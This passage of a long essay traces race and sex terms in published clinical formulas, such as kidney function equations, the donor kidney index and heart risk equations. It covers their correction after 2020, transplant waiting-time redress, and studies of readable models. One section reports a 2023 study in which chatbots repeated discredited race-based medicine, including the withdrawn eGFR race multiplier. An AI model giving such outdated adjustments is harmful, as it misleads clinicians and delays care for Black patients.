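| FRAX fracture calculator, US version: race | 2007 | By 2020 | Unchanged in June 2020 | Up to 13 / – | – |
| STONE score: points for not being Black | 2014 | 2016 | Unchanged in June 2020 | 2 / at least 4 | – |
| Childhood urinary infection calculator: race | 2018 | By 2020 | Unchanged in June 2020 | Up to 2 / – | – |

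The objection dates are less certain than the others. For the kidney equation, 2008 is the year of Hsu's study, which did not call for removing the multiplier. If the first objection was Eneanya's 2019 commentary, which did argue for a rethink, then it took 20 years for someone to object and 2 more to correct the equation. So whether doctors were slow to notice the fault or slow to act on it depends partly on what counts as an objection.

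Developers were still adding race terms while students were campaigning against old ones. In 2018, the year after Beth Israel dropped the kidney multiplier, a team published a calculator to help doctors decide which feverish children under two need a urine test. Its inputs are whether the child is under 12 months old, has a temperature above 39°C, is a girl or an uncircumcised boy, has another likely source of fever, and is fully or partly Black. According to Vyas and colleagues, it put the risk of infection about 2.5 times higher for children who were not Black. The American Academy of Pediatrics guidelines had rated Black children as low-risk since 2011, and critics had challenged those guidelines by 2020.

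### The 2020 catalogue

*Hidden in Plain Sight*, the source for the four unchanged tools, appeared online on 17 June 2020. Its table lists each tool's inputs, how race changed the result, and which patients the change could harm. Some of the adjustments were large. The US version of FRAX, which estimates the risk of a broken bone over ten years, multiplied a woman's risk by 0.43 if she was Black, 0.50 if she was Asian and 0.53 if she was Hispanic. It gave no estimate for Native American or multiracial patients.

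The article asks developers and doctors whether robust evidence supports any such term, whether there is a plausible cause behind it, and whether using it would reduce or worsen inequities. A reader can't answer these questions from the formula. The article says most of the harms "may" or "could" happen, because its authors had few data on how the tools affected patients. If Black women do break fewer bones, for example, FRAX would overstate their risk without the race term, and some of them would be put on drugs they don't need.

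Measuring the effect of race in one tool did not require its coefficients. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' calculator considers more than 60 variables, but anyone can enter a patient online and then change only the race. For a low-risk bypass operation, changing the patient's race from white to Black raised the estimated risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586%. The same test would work on a secret formula if its owner let people run it.

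The catalogue omits the pooled cohort equations, though national guidelines relied on them. It was explicitly a partial list, and its main concern was tools that could direct care away from minority patients. The pooled cohort equations more often put Black patients at higher risk, which led to recommendations for more treatment.

### The donor kidney index

Before 2009, surgeons sorted donated kidneys into two classes. A kidney was in the riskier class if the donor was 60 or older, or was in their fifties and had two of three problems: high creatinine, high blood pressure or death from a stroke. The Kidney Donor Risk Index replaced this with a finer scale. Poff (2024), in *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus*, recounts that its developers started with about twenty factors and dropped those that had no significant effect on whether the transplant failed. Race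 stayed in. The donor part of the formula looked like this:

index = e^(0.0128 × (age − 40) + 0.126 [if high blood pressure] + 0.130 [if diabetes] + 0.179 [if African American] + 0.240 [if hepatitis C] + …)

The national transplant network (OPTN) converts the result into a percentile. A score of 82% means that the kidney has a higher expected risk of failure than 82% of those recovered the year before. Kidneys that score above 85% fall in the worst of four bands, and patients must give written consent before they can be offered one. Surgeons often turn these kidneys down, and 71.2% of those recovered between March 2021 and March 2023 went unused, compared with 26% of all donated kidneys. In Poff's example, two donors differ only in race, and the Black donor's kidney scores 13 points higher, which puts it in the worst band.

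The race term was public before the network adopted the index in 2014. The *Kidney Proposal FAQ* (2012) listed ethnicity among the "Ten medical factors" that the score would use.

In 2017 researchers proposed replacing race with a test for certain variants of a gene called APOL1. Poff cites evidence that these variants, rather than race, explain why some kidneys fail early, and reports that only 13% of African Americans have them. Suppose they explain the whole difference. An average failure rate of 1.2 times normal among Black donors' kidneys would then mean about 2.5 times normal for the 13% and a normal rate for the other 87%:

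0.13 × 2.5 + 0.87 × 1 ≈ 1.2

The index gave every Black donor the same 1.2, which was too high for most of them and far too low for the rest.

The network's Minority Affairs Committee considered three options. It set aside the genetic test because a large study of it was not due to finish until late 2025. It also decided against deleting the race term without changing the other weights, as several hospitals had done with the kidney function equation. It chose to run a new regression without race or hepatitis C, which doctors could now cure.

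*Updating the kidney donor risk index* (Miller, Poff and colleagues, 2025) first re-estimated the old formula on 50,769 transplants from 2018 to 2021. The weight for hepatitis C fell from 0.24 to −0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the weight for race fell only from 0.18 to 0.15. The committee removed both terms, though only the hepatitis C term had stopped predicting failure.

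Manski would object to removing the second, since ignoring a predictive fact can only make a doctor's decisions worse. But the loss was small, because the model scored about 0.6 with or without the two terms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The revision also nearly doubled the weight the index gives to donor diabetes, from 0.130 to 0.258, according to OPTN's official notice, *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus* (2024). Removing race and hepatitis C changed none of the remaining donor weights by as much as 10%, so the increase came from the newer transplant data. Miller and colleagues advised OPTN to watch what happens to kidneys from donors with diabetes.

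The new index took effect on 31 October 2024. *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus* (Booker, 2025) compared the six months before and after. The median score for Black donors improved from 69% to 58%, and the share of Black donors in the worst band fell from 36% to 22%. Scores got worse for everyone else, as they must on a percentile scale. The share of Black donors' kidneys that went unused fell from 31.5% to 29.0%, a drop of roughly 50 kidneys. The registry's model had predicted a drop of only 39 over four years.

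However, the new score may not account for all of the increase in kidney use. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) found that surgeons used more kidneys from every group of donors in the first year, but noted that other rules changed at about the same time. For Black donors, the share of kidneys used rose from 66.9% to 71.5% overall but fell within most score bands. The overall gain came mainly from kidneys moving into bands where surgeons are more willing to accept them.

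### The heart disease equations

The pooled cohort equations were separate equations for Black women, white women, Black men and white men, each with its own weights for age, cholesterol, blood pressure and other factors. They therefore had no single race coefficient to read, and the effect of race depended on the patient's other risk factors. Guidelines told doctors to discuss statins, the main cholesterol-lowering drugs, with patients whose ten-year risk was above 7.5%.

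In 2018, *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations for Estimating Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reported that 3.9 million Black adults, a third of those eligible, had extreme risk estimates, either less than 70% or more than 250% of the estimates for otherwise identical white adults.

Vasan and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Differences in estimates for 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease*, ran the published equations on 51,840 invented combinations of risk factors and excluded results below 1% or above 30%. Among men, 6,357 combinations put a Black man above the 7.5% threshold and an otherwise identical white man below it, while 391 did the reverse. In the most extreme case, a 45-year-old smoker with diabetes and treated high blood pressure had a risk of 28.8% if he was Black and 6.0% if he was white. But a 40-year-old smoker with very high cholesterol had a risk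 of 5.0% if he was Black and 17.9% if he was white. Vasan and van den Heuvel judged differences of this size biologically implausible. Every weight had been public since 2013, but these results would have been hard to see without running the equations.

The American Heart Association released a successor called PREVENT in November 2023. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* describes its data, which covered 3.2 million adults. PREVENT adds kidney function as an input and leaves out race, though doctors can choose to include a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. Dropping race appears to reduce accuracy only slightly. HealthDay's *Risk prediction equations for atherosclerotic CVD perform similarly by race* describes a study of 11,638 people in which race-specific equations ranked patients hardly any better than the alternatives.

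National guidelines took longer to change. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, explain that the 2026 cholesterol guideline replaced the old equations with PREVENT and lowered the threshold for recommending drugs from 7.5% to 5%. The old equations had overestimated risk, so keeping the 7.5% threshold with PREVENT would have left many people untreated. The lung specialists, by contrast, kept cutoffs that dated from their old equations.

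Some developers still include race on purpose. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* presents a model newer than PREVENT. In the group it covers, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. Its developers argue that leaving race out would underestimate risk for the patients who have the most heart disease, and that neighbourhood averages don't describe individuals well. But they estimate that the race term adds only about 3 percentage points to a typical Black patient's risk. The other inputs must account for most of the 15-point gap.

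### Age or date

The six corrected formulas were published over a span of 39 years but corrected over a span of three, or five if the heart equations count as corrected only in 2026. By the start of 2021, the six had been in print for a combined 122 years without a national body correcting the disputed feature. All six corrections came within the next four years. Something that happened around 2020 explains this timing better than the slow accumulation of readers does. If years of public availability led to correction, formulas would tend to be corrected a similar number of years after publication, so their correction dates would be widely scattered too.

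The test's most serious weakness is how formulas enter the sample. If specialists had quietly removed a race term from a formula in 2012, nobody would have put that formula in a 2020 catalogue, and it would probably be missing from the table too. The lack of early corrections is therefore partly an artefact of where people looked. This selection effect can't explain why corrections came so quickly after 2020, but another might, because controversial formulas are more likely both to change and to be written about.

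The six corrections also influenced one another. Northwestern University's *New AHA equations predict heart disease risk younger and without using race* (2023) says the decision to drop race followed the example of the National Kidney Foundation. Members of that foundation and the American Society of Nephrology sat on the working group for the donor index. Josef Coresh, vice chair of the group that wrote the PREVENT statement, had earlier worked on the kidney function equation with Levey. The six corrections may therefore be one large event and its consequences rather than six separate tests.

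MELD is a partial check on whether the protests of 2020 set off the corrections, because the protests were about race and MELD's fault concerned sex. Its correction in 2023 may have come from attention to fairness spreading or from fifteen years of registry data, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

### Rival triggers

Student pressure came first and changed policy one hospital at a time, in Boston in 2017 and at the University of Washington in June 2020. No national body dropped the kidney multiplier in the five years after Nutt's question in 2015. By then, students had worked out the argument and a few hospitals had shown that laboratories could make the switch, so national bodies could draw on both when they decided to act.

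The murder of George Floyd by a police officer on 25 May 2020 fits the timing best. Mass General Brigham dropped the multiplier about a month later, and the two kidney organisations announced their task force on 2 July. *Hidden in Plain Sight* came out 23 days after the murder, so it was almost certainly written beforehand, but it gained a much more receptive audience. COVID-19 was killing Black Americans at higher rates in the same months, which also drew attention to race and health, and the two influences can't be separated by date.

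In September 2020, two months after the kidney task force began, the House Ways and Means Committee wrote to medical societies about race in clinical formulas. Its letters can't have started the kidney review, though they may have led other societies to act sooner.

New data mattered most for the lung and heart formulas. Outcome studies persuaded lung specialists who had disagreed in 2021, and the heart association would have had reason to replace the old equations even if they had not included race, because they overestimated risk. For kidney function, childbirth and lungs, the developers built the new formula from the same data as the old one or from data in the same registry. They could have done this years earlier if someone had asked, so the lack of a substitute explains little of the delay. For the donor index, the committee asked for a recalculation in August 2023 and received it in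 September.

The hepatitis C term in the donor index suggests that race terms lasted partly because people rarely update published formulas, and not only because they disagreed about race. The same specialists saw both terms in the same formula, and removing the hepatitis C term did not require anyone to change their mind about race. Effective hepatitis C drugs arrived in 2014, and a 2017 trial showed that, with these drugs, surgeons could give infected kidneys to uninfected patients. The term still stayed for another seven years, until it was removed along with the race term.

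### How far the movement spread

The American Medical Association surveyed medical societies in January and February 2023 about their efforts to remove harmful race-based formulas. *Efforts in Organized Medicine to Eliminate Harmful Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* (Cleveland Manchanda, Aikens and colleagues, 2024) reports that half of the 64 societies that answered the question had achieved their aims (10) or were working on it (22). Another 12 had not considered acting, and 8 thought the issue did not apply to them.

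These figures probably overstate how active societies were. Only 68 of 204 societies completed the survey, and those that cared about the issue had more reason to reply. If none of the others had done anything, the active share would be 16% instead of 50%. Specialty societies, which developed or endorsed most of the formulas, had the lowest response rate, at 26%. An aim could also count as "achieved" without a new formula. One success was a resolution by the Medical Society of Delaware, which then used it to press the state's hospitals and laboratories to change.

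### What being able to read the formulas contributed

Because the formulas were published, three authors with no special access could compile a table of disputed race terms from across medicine, and hospitals could then search their own software for the same terms. *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* describes how Mass General Brigham set out to count every race-adjusted calculator in its Epic records system.

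It also let them estimate the effect of a change before anyone made it. Poff cites a registry study that refitted the donor index without race and found that the share of Black donors in the worst band would fall from 31% to 18%, close to the 16% for other donors. The committee could therefore tell the public roughly what to expect. Besides the formula, the researchers needed transplant records, which the registry already had.

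Making the change was then simple. Laboratories could switch kidney equations by reprogramming a few numbers. For the donor index, hospitals didn't have to do anything, because the network updated its own computer system. Even so, four and a half months passed between the board's approval and the first use of the new score.

Publication was therefore most useful after people had decided to act. In the summer of 2020, a society that wanted to remove a race term could find it in a journal, test alternatives and propose new numbers, while a hospital with a secret score would have needed an audit first. This advantage was limited, though, because Obermeyer and colleagues had already exposed the bias in the cost-based score in 2019, before the protests and without its weights.

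## From a revised formula to changed practice and redress

A better formula helps patients only once laboratories and clinics use it, and even then it does not restore what people lost under the old one. The kidney equation is the best-documented American case of both problems, because transplant hospitals had to review old blood tests and correct the effects of the race multiplier one patient at a time.

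### How fast laboratories switched

The College of American Pathologists surveyed laboratories in March 2022, six months after the national task force recommended the new equation. About three quarters knew of the change, but only about 30% had made it (Bonislawski, 2022, *CAP Survey Sees Labs Aware of New Kidney Function Equations*). *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* reports that by 2023, 65.8% of laboratories were using the new creatinine equation and another 7.3% had adopted the more accurate version that adds cystatin C.

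These figures give a small clinic's laboratory the same weight as a national chain, so they understate how many patients got the new estimate. LabCorp switched in February 2022 and Quest Diagnostics in July, and Williams notes that the two companies handle more than 40% of American tests. By late October 2022, 70% of recent laboratory reports in a large database of Epic records used the new equation. Williams, who opposed the change, sees this speed as a fault because it left no time for debate.

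Large organisations with central control moved fastest. The Veterans Affairs health system told all its laboratories to switch by 1 April 2022, and most reported that they had, according to AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care*. Elsewhere the decision was local, and Jones, who co-wrote *Hidden in Plain Sight*, told For The Record that each of more than 6,000 American hospitals had to make it for itself. Hoenig, whose student had questioned the multiplier in Boston, blamed the delay on the work of reprogramming laboratory computers, "and then, just inertia".

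Uptake was still uneven five years after the recommendation. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) summarises a panel of clinicians who had made the change. At MultiCare, a health system in Washington State, a nurse practitioner had to win over the diversity committee, the laboratory, kidney and hormone specialists, the emergency department and several executive committees. At Cook County Health in Chicago, nobody objected, but doctors then had to tell some patients for the first time that they had chronic kidney disease. Some small bedside analysers can't easily be updated. The panel advised treating these analysers' results as a stopgap and sending a sample to a laboratory at least once a year.

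### Drug doses and lung tests

Pharmacists were slower to change than laboratories. Many set doses with the Cockcroft-Gault equation of 1976, the early formula based on data from 249 white men. It has no race term for anyone to campaign against, and it stayed in use for five decades while laboratories adopted three newer equations in turn. Its long use, like that of the hepatitis C term in the donor kidney index, suggests that formulas often last because replacing them is tedious.

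In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation and five pharmacy organisations urged the whole country to use the 2021 equation for drug decisions (National Kidney Foundation, 2026). Pharmacists also have to adjust the result for the patient's size, because laboratories report eGFR for a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres, while the rate at which a drug leaves the body depends on the patient's actual size. For a large man with an eGFR of 50 and a body surface of 2.1 square metres, the adjusted figure is 50 × 2.1 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 61. A month after that recommendation, the foundation set up a network to help hospitals make the switch. Its announcement lists pharmacists, prescribers, laboratories, software teams and publishers of drug reference works among those who have to coordinate.

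Pharmacy leaders at MultiCare had resisted the new equation because they worried about doses, and the evidence on that risk is mixed. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* gives detailed results from the study of 340 Black patients that defenders of the multiplier had cited. Removing the race term increased the number who would have received a reduced dose or no treatment by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. But that study removed the term from the 2009 equation, which then gives lower estimates for Black patients than the refitted 2021 equation does. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* tested the 2021 equation on 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones and found little effect on doses of diabetes drugs. The studies covered different drugs as well as different equations, so the second does not settle the question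 for chemotherapy.

Progress on lung tests is harder to measure because no count of laboratories comparable to the pathologists' survey has accompanied the 2023 recommendation to drop race. One local effort, evaluated by the NYC Health Department, gives some idea of the pace. In its first two years, a coalition that set out to remove race from three formulas had removed it from one across seven health systems. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from such tools, but Oza's *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (2026) points out that dozens remain.

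### Giving back lost waiting time

As a first step, the board of the national transplant network (OPTN) prohibited hospitals in June 2022 from using any eGFR with a race term to decide when a patient qualified for the kidney waiting list. The ban took effect on 27 July. Two years later, OPTN (2024) found that the share of Black patients among people joining the list had risen slightly. The ban did not help patients already on the list whose start dates the multiplier had delayed.

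The board approved a second policy for these patients in December 2022, and it took effect on 5 January 2023. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022) had proposed making hospitals' participation voluntary. The final policy instead required every kidney programme, by 3 January 2024, to check its whole list, apply for waiting-time credit for each eligible patient and sign a statement that it had done so. Programmes must still check every patient who joins the list.

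To qualify, a patient must be registered as Black and have an old test result that was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it. The network then moves the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that test (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*).

The 59-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 had an eGFR of 20.9 with the multiplier and 18.0 without it. If his laboratory printed both figures, as most did, the hospital only has to send in the report. If it printed only the 20.9, anyone can get the other figure by dividing by 1.159. Under the 2009 equation, every Black patient with a recorded result above 20 and no higher than 23.2 (20 × 1.159) had lost time. Under the 1999 equation, the upper limit was 24.2.

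Finding the old results was much harder than doing the arithmetic. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) describes the search at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. Staff wrote to everyone on the waiting list, then searched the records of 274 Black patients by hand for the earliest qualifying result. By the time staff reached their names, 26 patients had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list for other reasons and 9 had died. Of the other 213, 109 got credit, and the centre found no qualifying result for 104. The 109 gained an average of 2.7 years (median 1.7), and one patient gained 21 years.

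### What the credit achieved

A national study led by Rohan Khazanchi appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 181,314 kidney transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black, between January 2022 and June 2025. The team used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend in an outcome before a policy begins, then any jump at the start date and any change in slope afterwards. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) gives the main results.

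| Measure | Black candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Jump when the policy began, in transplants per 1,000 listings | 5.3 more | 0.6 more (not significant) |
| Monthly trend afterwards, per 1,000 listings | 0.10 fewer | 0.10 fewer |

In all, 21,119 people received a total of 51,061 years of credit. The mean was 2.4 years and the median was again 1.7. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test helps Black* (2026) reports that 7,484 of them had a new kidney by June 2025.

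The credit probably caused much of the jump. Other candidates had no similar rise, and HCPLive (2026) reports that transplants from living donors did not change significantly in either group. The credit would not be expected to affect those transplants, because a patient with a living donor doesn't need a place in the queue. Lyden and colleagues, who work for the national transplant registry, had already found a rise only among Black candidates in the first 14 months, after adjusting for differences such as age, diagnosis and time on dialysis. They found no difference between the groups in the trend of deaths on the list.

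The transplant rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month, or 3 per 1,000 over the 30 months to June 2025, which is more than half of the initial gain. But the trend was the same for other candidates, so Black candidates kept their gain relative to them. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, says the rate has flattened because the credit corrected a historical disadvantage and that correction is now complete. The credit moved one group forward once, and it can't help patients who never reach the list.

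When the supply of kidneys is fixed, moving one person forward moves someone else back. An editorial published with the study therefore went too far in taking the results as proof that helping Black patients had not come at others' expense. Khazanchi himself cautioned that the transplant rate for other patients may have held up because more kidneys became available in those years. Without the policy, some of those extra kidneys would have gone to other people. A fairer defence of the credit is that it gave Black patients places they should already have had.

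### Who was left out

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit, which surprised Khazanchi. The exact share is uncertain. Oza gives 27%, but the 21,119 people who received credit would be 37% of the roughly 56,400 Black candidates in the study, so the 27% must be based on a larger total. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) describes a separate study by Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado, which found that 32% of Black candidates' listings gained time in the first year.

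Not everyone without credit was wrongly denied it. Some people learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail and they need emergency dialysis. The multiplier may never have delayed them, because no doctor was testing them. Others had the tests, but in an emergency department, a family doctor's office or a commercial laboratory whose files the transplant centre couldn't see. Shares also differed between centres. Obayemi and colleagues compare their 39.8% with 26% and 54.3% at two others. Schold suggests that some centres may have been better at finding old results or may have had more patients who qualified.

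The remedy therefore favours people who had regular care. It may credit some of them with more waiting time than they lost, because it counts from the day of the blood test and assumes a doctor would have listed the patient immediately. A patient who had no doctor gets nothing, even if poverty or distance delayed the diagnosis.

The remedy also depends on the same crude racial category as the multiplier. A hospital can apply only for patients listed as Black or African American in the network's computer system. A man with one Black parent could have had the multiplier applied to his blood tests in 2015 and still be ineligible because a clerk later registered him as white.

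In 2025 the network tightened the rules, after its compliance committee concluded that transplant programmes needed clearer instructions. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), in effect since 10 September 2025, requires each programme to have a written procedure for confirming patients' race, name the sources it searches for old results, and tell every patient whether they qualify. Programmes had until 11 September 2026 to notify everyone who had registered since 4 January 2024. Poff (2025) records that transplant hospitals were the only type of member to oppose the plan, mostly because of the work of writing to past registrants. The network kept the notification requirement but decided that a standard list of sources would be too prescriptive, so a thorough search is still more likely at a centre with the staff to do one.

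Some patients have sued. In February 2026 a judge let a Black veteran's civil rights suit proceed against the United Network for Organ Sharing, which has long run the transplant system under federal contract. The veteran alleges that inflated kidney scores delayed his transplant (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*).

### Why a published formula made redress possible

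Being able to read the kidney equation helped more with redress than with any earlier step in correcting it. Once specialists had agreed that the multiplier was a fault, hospitals across the country could calculate how it had changed each patient's result from a creatinine level, age and sex, without the developers' help or a new study. An outcome audit could have shown that Black patients as a group waited too long, but not when a particular patient should have joined the transplant waiting list.

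This kind of redress is possible even when the formula is secret. The company that owns the cost-based score could rerun old insurance claims through a corrected version and identify patients who should have had a place in a care programme. But the company would have to choose to do so, or a court or regulator would have to make it, and patients and hospitals would have to trust the result.

Redress was possible for kidney patients for another reason, unrelated to legibility. Their time on the waiting list accumulates, so the network can add to it. The liver score MELD ranks people by how ill they are now. Anyone could recompute the points that a woman should have had in 2012, but those points can't be added to her current score. Lung tests are closer to the kidney case when money is at stake. A laboratory that kept a worker's breath measurements, height, age and sex can calculate whether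 a race-neutral equation would have changed a disability award, and Khazanchi has been pressing for that kind of remedy.

### Federal rules on disclosure and discrimination

Two federal rules from 2024 were meant to make correction depend less on volunteers. The Department of Health and Human Services issued one under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper formulas as well as software. From May 2025 it required hospitals and clinics to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

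That duty to search is based on a tool's listed inputs. A search would have found the kidney multiplier but not the old MELD or the cost-based score, although the general ban applied to both. Hospitals would have to flag the revised MELD because it adds points for women.

The other rule came from the federal office that certifies electronic health record software. From January 2025 it required developers to give users information about each predictive tool they supplied, including what the tool predicts, whether it uses race and how well it performed in testing. This was roughly the information that had proved most useful in the sepsis and cost cases. Developers did not have to publish the weights. In December 2025 the same office proposed to remove these requirements as part of wider deregulation. Without them, hospitals would have to rely on vendors to disclose voluntarily what their tools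 predict.

### Withdrawn formulas in chatbots

However, nobody can recall the copies of a published formula. The kidney equation with its race multiplier is still in textbooks, old web pages and bedside analysers, and language models learn from such text. In 2023 Omiye and colleagues tested four chatbots in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*. They asked each model nine questions, five times each, including how to calculate eGFR. Every model repeated discredited ideas about race in some answers, and some justified the kidney adjustment with the old claim about muscle mass. The answers also varied when the team repeated a question, so a single correct reply was weak evidence that a model was reliable.

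Developers have since replaced all four models, so these results can't show how often current chatbots make the mistake. But anyone can check a particular chatbot, because the equations give different answers for the same patient. Given a 59-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.5, a chatbot that uses the 2021 equation should answer 19.3. An answer of 20.9 means it has used the 2009 equation with the multiplier, and 21.8 points to the 1999 equation. This test can find the fault without anyone reading the chatbot's billions of weights, but it works only because the formulas are public.

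## Experiments on people reading simple models

Nobody counted the readers who looked at a faulty clinical formula and missed the fault. Researchers can measure this by giving people a model with a known fault and recording who notices. The results are less encouraging than the best-known success of a readable model, in which doctors noticed that a pneumonia model counted asthma as protective.

### The asthma term

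In the mid-1990s an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that the project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. The project also tried a program that learned simple if-then rules, one of which predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that relied on this rule would have sent home patients who needed that care.

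The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them on patients. It knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but worried that the network had learned other patterns of this kind, perhaps about pregnant women, that nobody would notice. It chose readable models such as logistic regression instead. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the team could change that weight by hand. On one of the project's two datasets, this choice lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.77.

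Reading the model revealed a fault that an audit of past outcomes, like those of MELD and the cost-based score, would have missed. Asthmatic patients did die less often, so the predictions would have matched the deaths. The error would have appeared only after hospitals began sending these patients home. Someone could also have found it without reading the model, by changing a patient's asthma entry and watching the predicted risk fall, but only if they had thought to test asthma.

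The fault came from the models' target, which was death under the care that patients usually received. Doctors needed to know who would die if sent home. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) describes the same kind of model as good for health insurers, who want to know what usually happens, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

Correction was also unusually easy because the people who spotted the rule controlled the model and had not yet released it. They did not need to persuade a professional society or wait for laboratories to switch.

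### How to read and edit an additive model

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the pneumonia patients with a newer type of readable model, called a generalised additive model. It has the form:

score = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + ten terms for pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve whose shape is fitted to the data. For example, the curve for age is flat up to 50 and rises steeply from 66 to 90. A reader sees 56 graphs instead of a list of weights. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.843) and two less readable methods.

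Each curve averages zero across all the patients, so it shows how far a fact moves someone from the average risk of about 10%, which corresponds to a score of −2.2. Being 86 adds about 0.35 to the score, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. A patient with both, and otherwise average, has a score of −0.85. The formula the childbirth calculator uses to turn a score into a probability gives this patient a 30% risk of death. If asthma subtracted 0.3, a made-up figure, the same patient with asthma would have a risk of 24%.

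To edit the model, an expert can set the asthma term to zero, which returns this patient's risk to 30%, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. A term of 0.3 would make the risk 37%. Setting it to zero is probably not enough, because Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatic patients have a much higher risk than others if they stay out of hospital. But almost all of these patients received intensive treatment, so the expert can't learn from the data how much higher the risk is and has to guess the right value.

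The graphs also exposed faults that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the old neural network had probably learned the pattern for chest pain too, but that nobody knew because the rule-learning program had not produced a rule about it. This doesn't fully explain the oversight, because the project also had a readable logistic regression. It probably gave chest pain a negative weight, which people could have seen for twenty years.

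Two papers describe limits on what a reader can conclude from such graphs. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that different sets of curves can fit the same data, and urge caution in calling these models interpretable. Rosenberger (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, notes that equally accurate readable models can describe the same relationships differently. A reader might find a suspicious asthma curve in one version, while another divides the same effect among wheezing, lung disease and breathing rate.

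### Rudin's argument for readable models

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can read directly. Many developers instead build a model that nobody can read and explain it afterwards, usually with a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether the case at hand is in the other 10%.

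An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a hidden model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. A simpler model that uses race might closely match those predictions, but anyone who used it to explain a prediction to a defendant would wrongly say that the prediction depended on race.

Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models are less accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%.

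Her point about accuracy applies mainly to tables of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure, and she accepts that readability is much harder to define for images. Her argument about explanations rests largely on logic. But her claim that people can detect bias much more easily in a readable model is about human behaviour and needs testing.

### People who can see the weights

The most direct test gave people identical predictions and varied only whether they could see how the model made them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its weights, including $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about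 each apartment.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-fact model's weights were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. Everyone then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

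In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. They tested this on another 800 people by showing some of them a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The weights again made people worse at correcting the price if they had not seen the message, but made no significant difference if they had.

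These participants were members of the public who were paid a few dollars to price a series of apartments, and nobody had asked them to inspect the model. The researchers did inspect it, saw at once that it overvalued bathrooms, and used this to design the misleading apartment. They say that a hidden model would have made this harder. Seeing the weights therefore helped the people reviewing the model but hindered the people using it. Similarly, the kidney equation's race multiplier was questioned mostly by people who studied the equation, not by those who used it daily.

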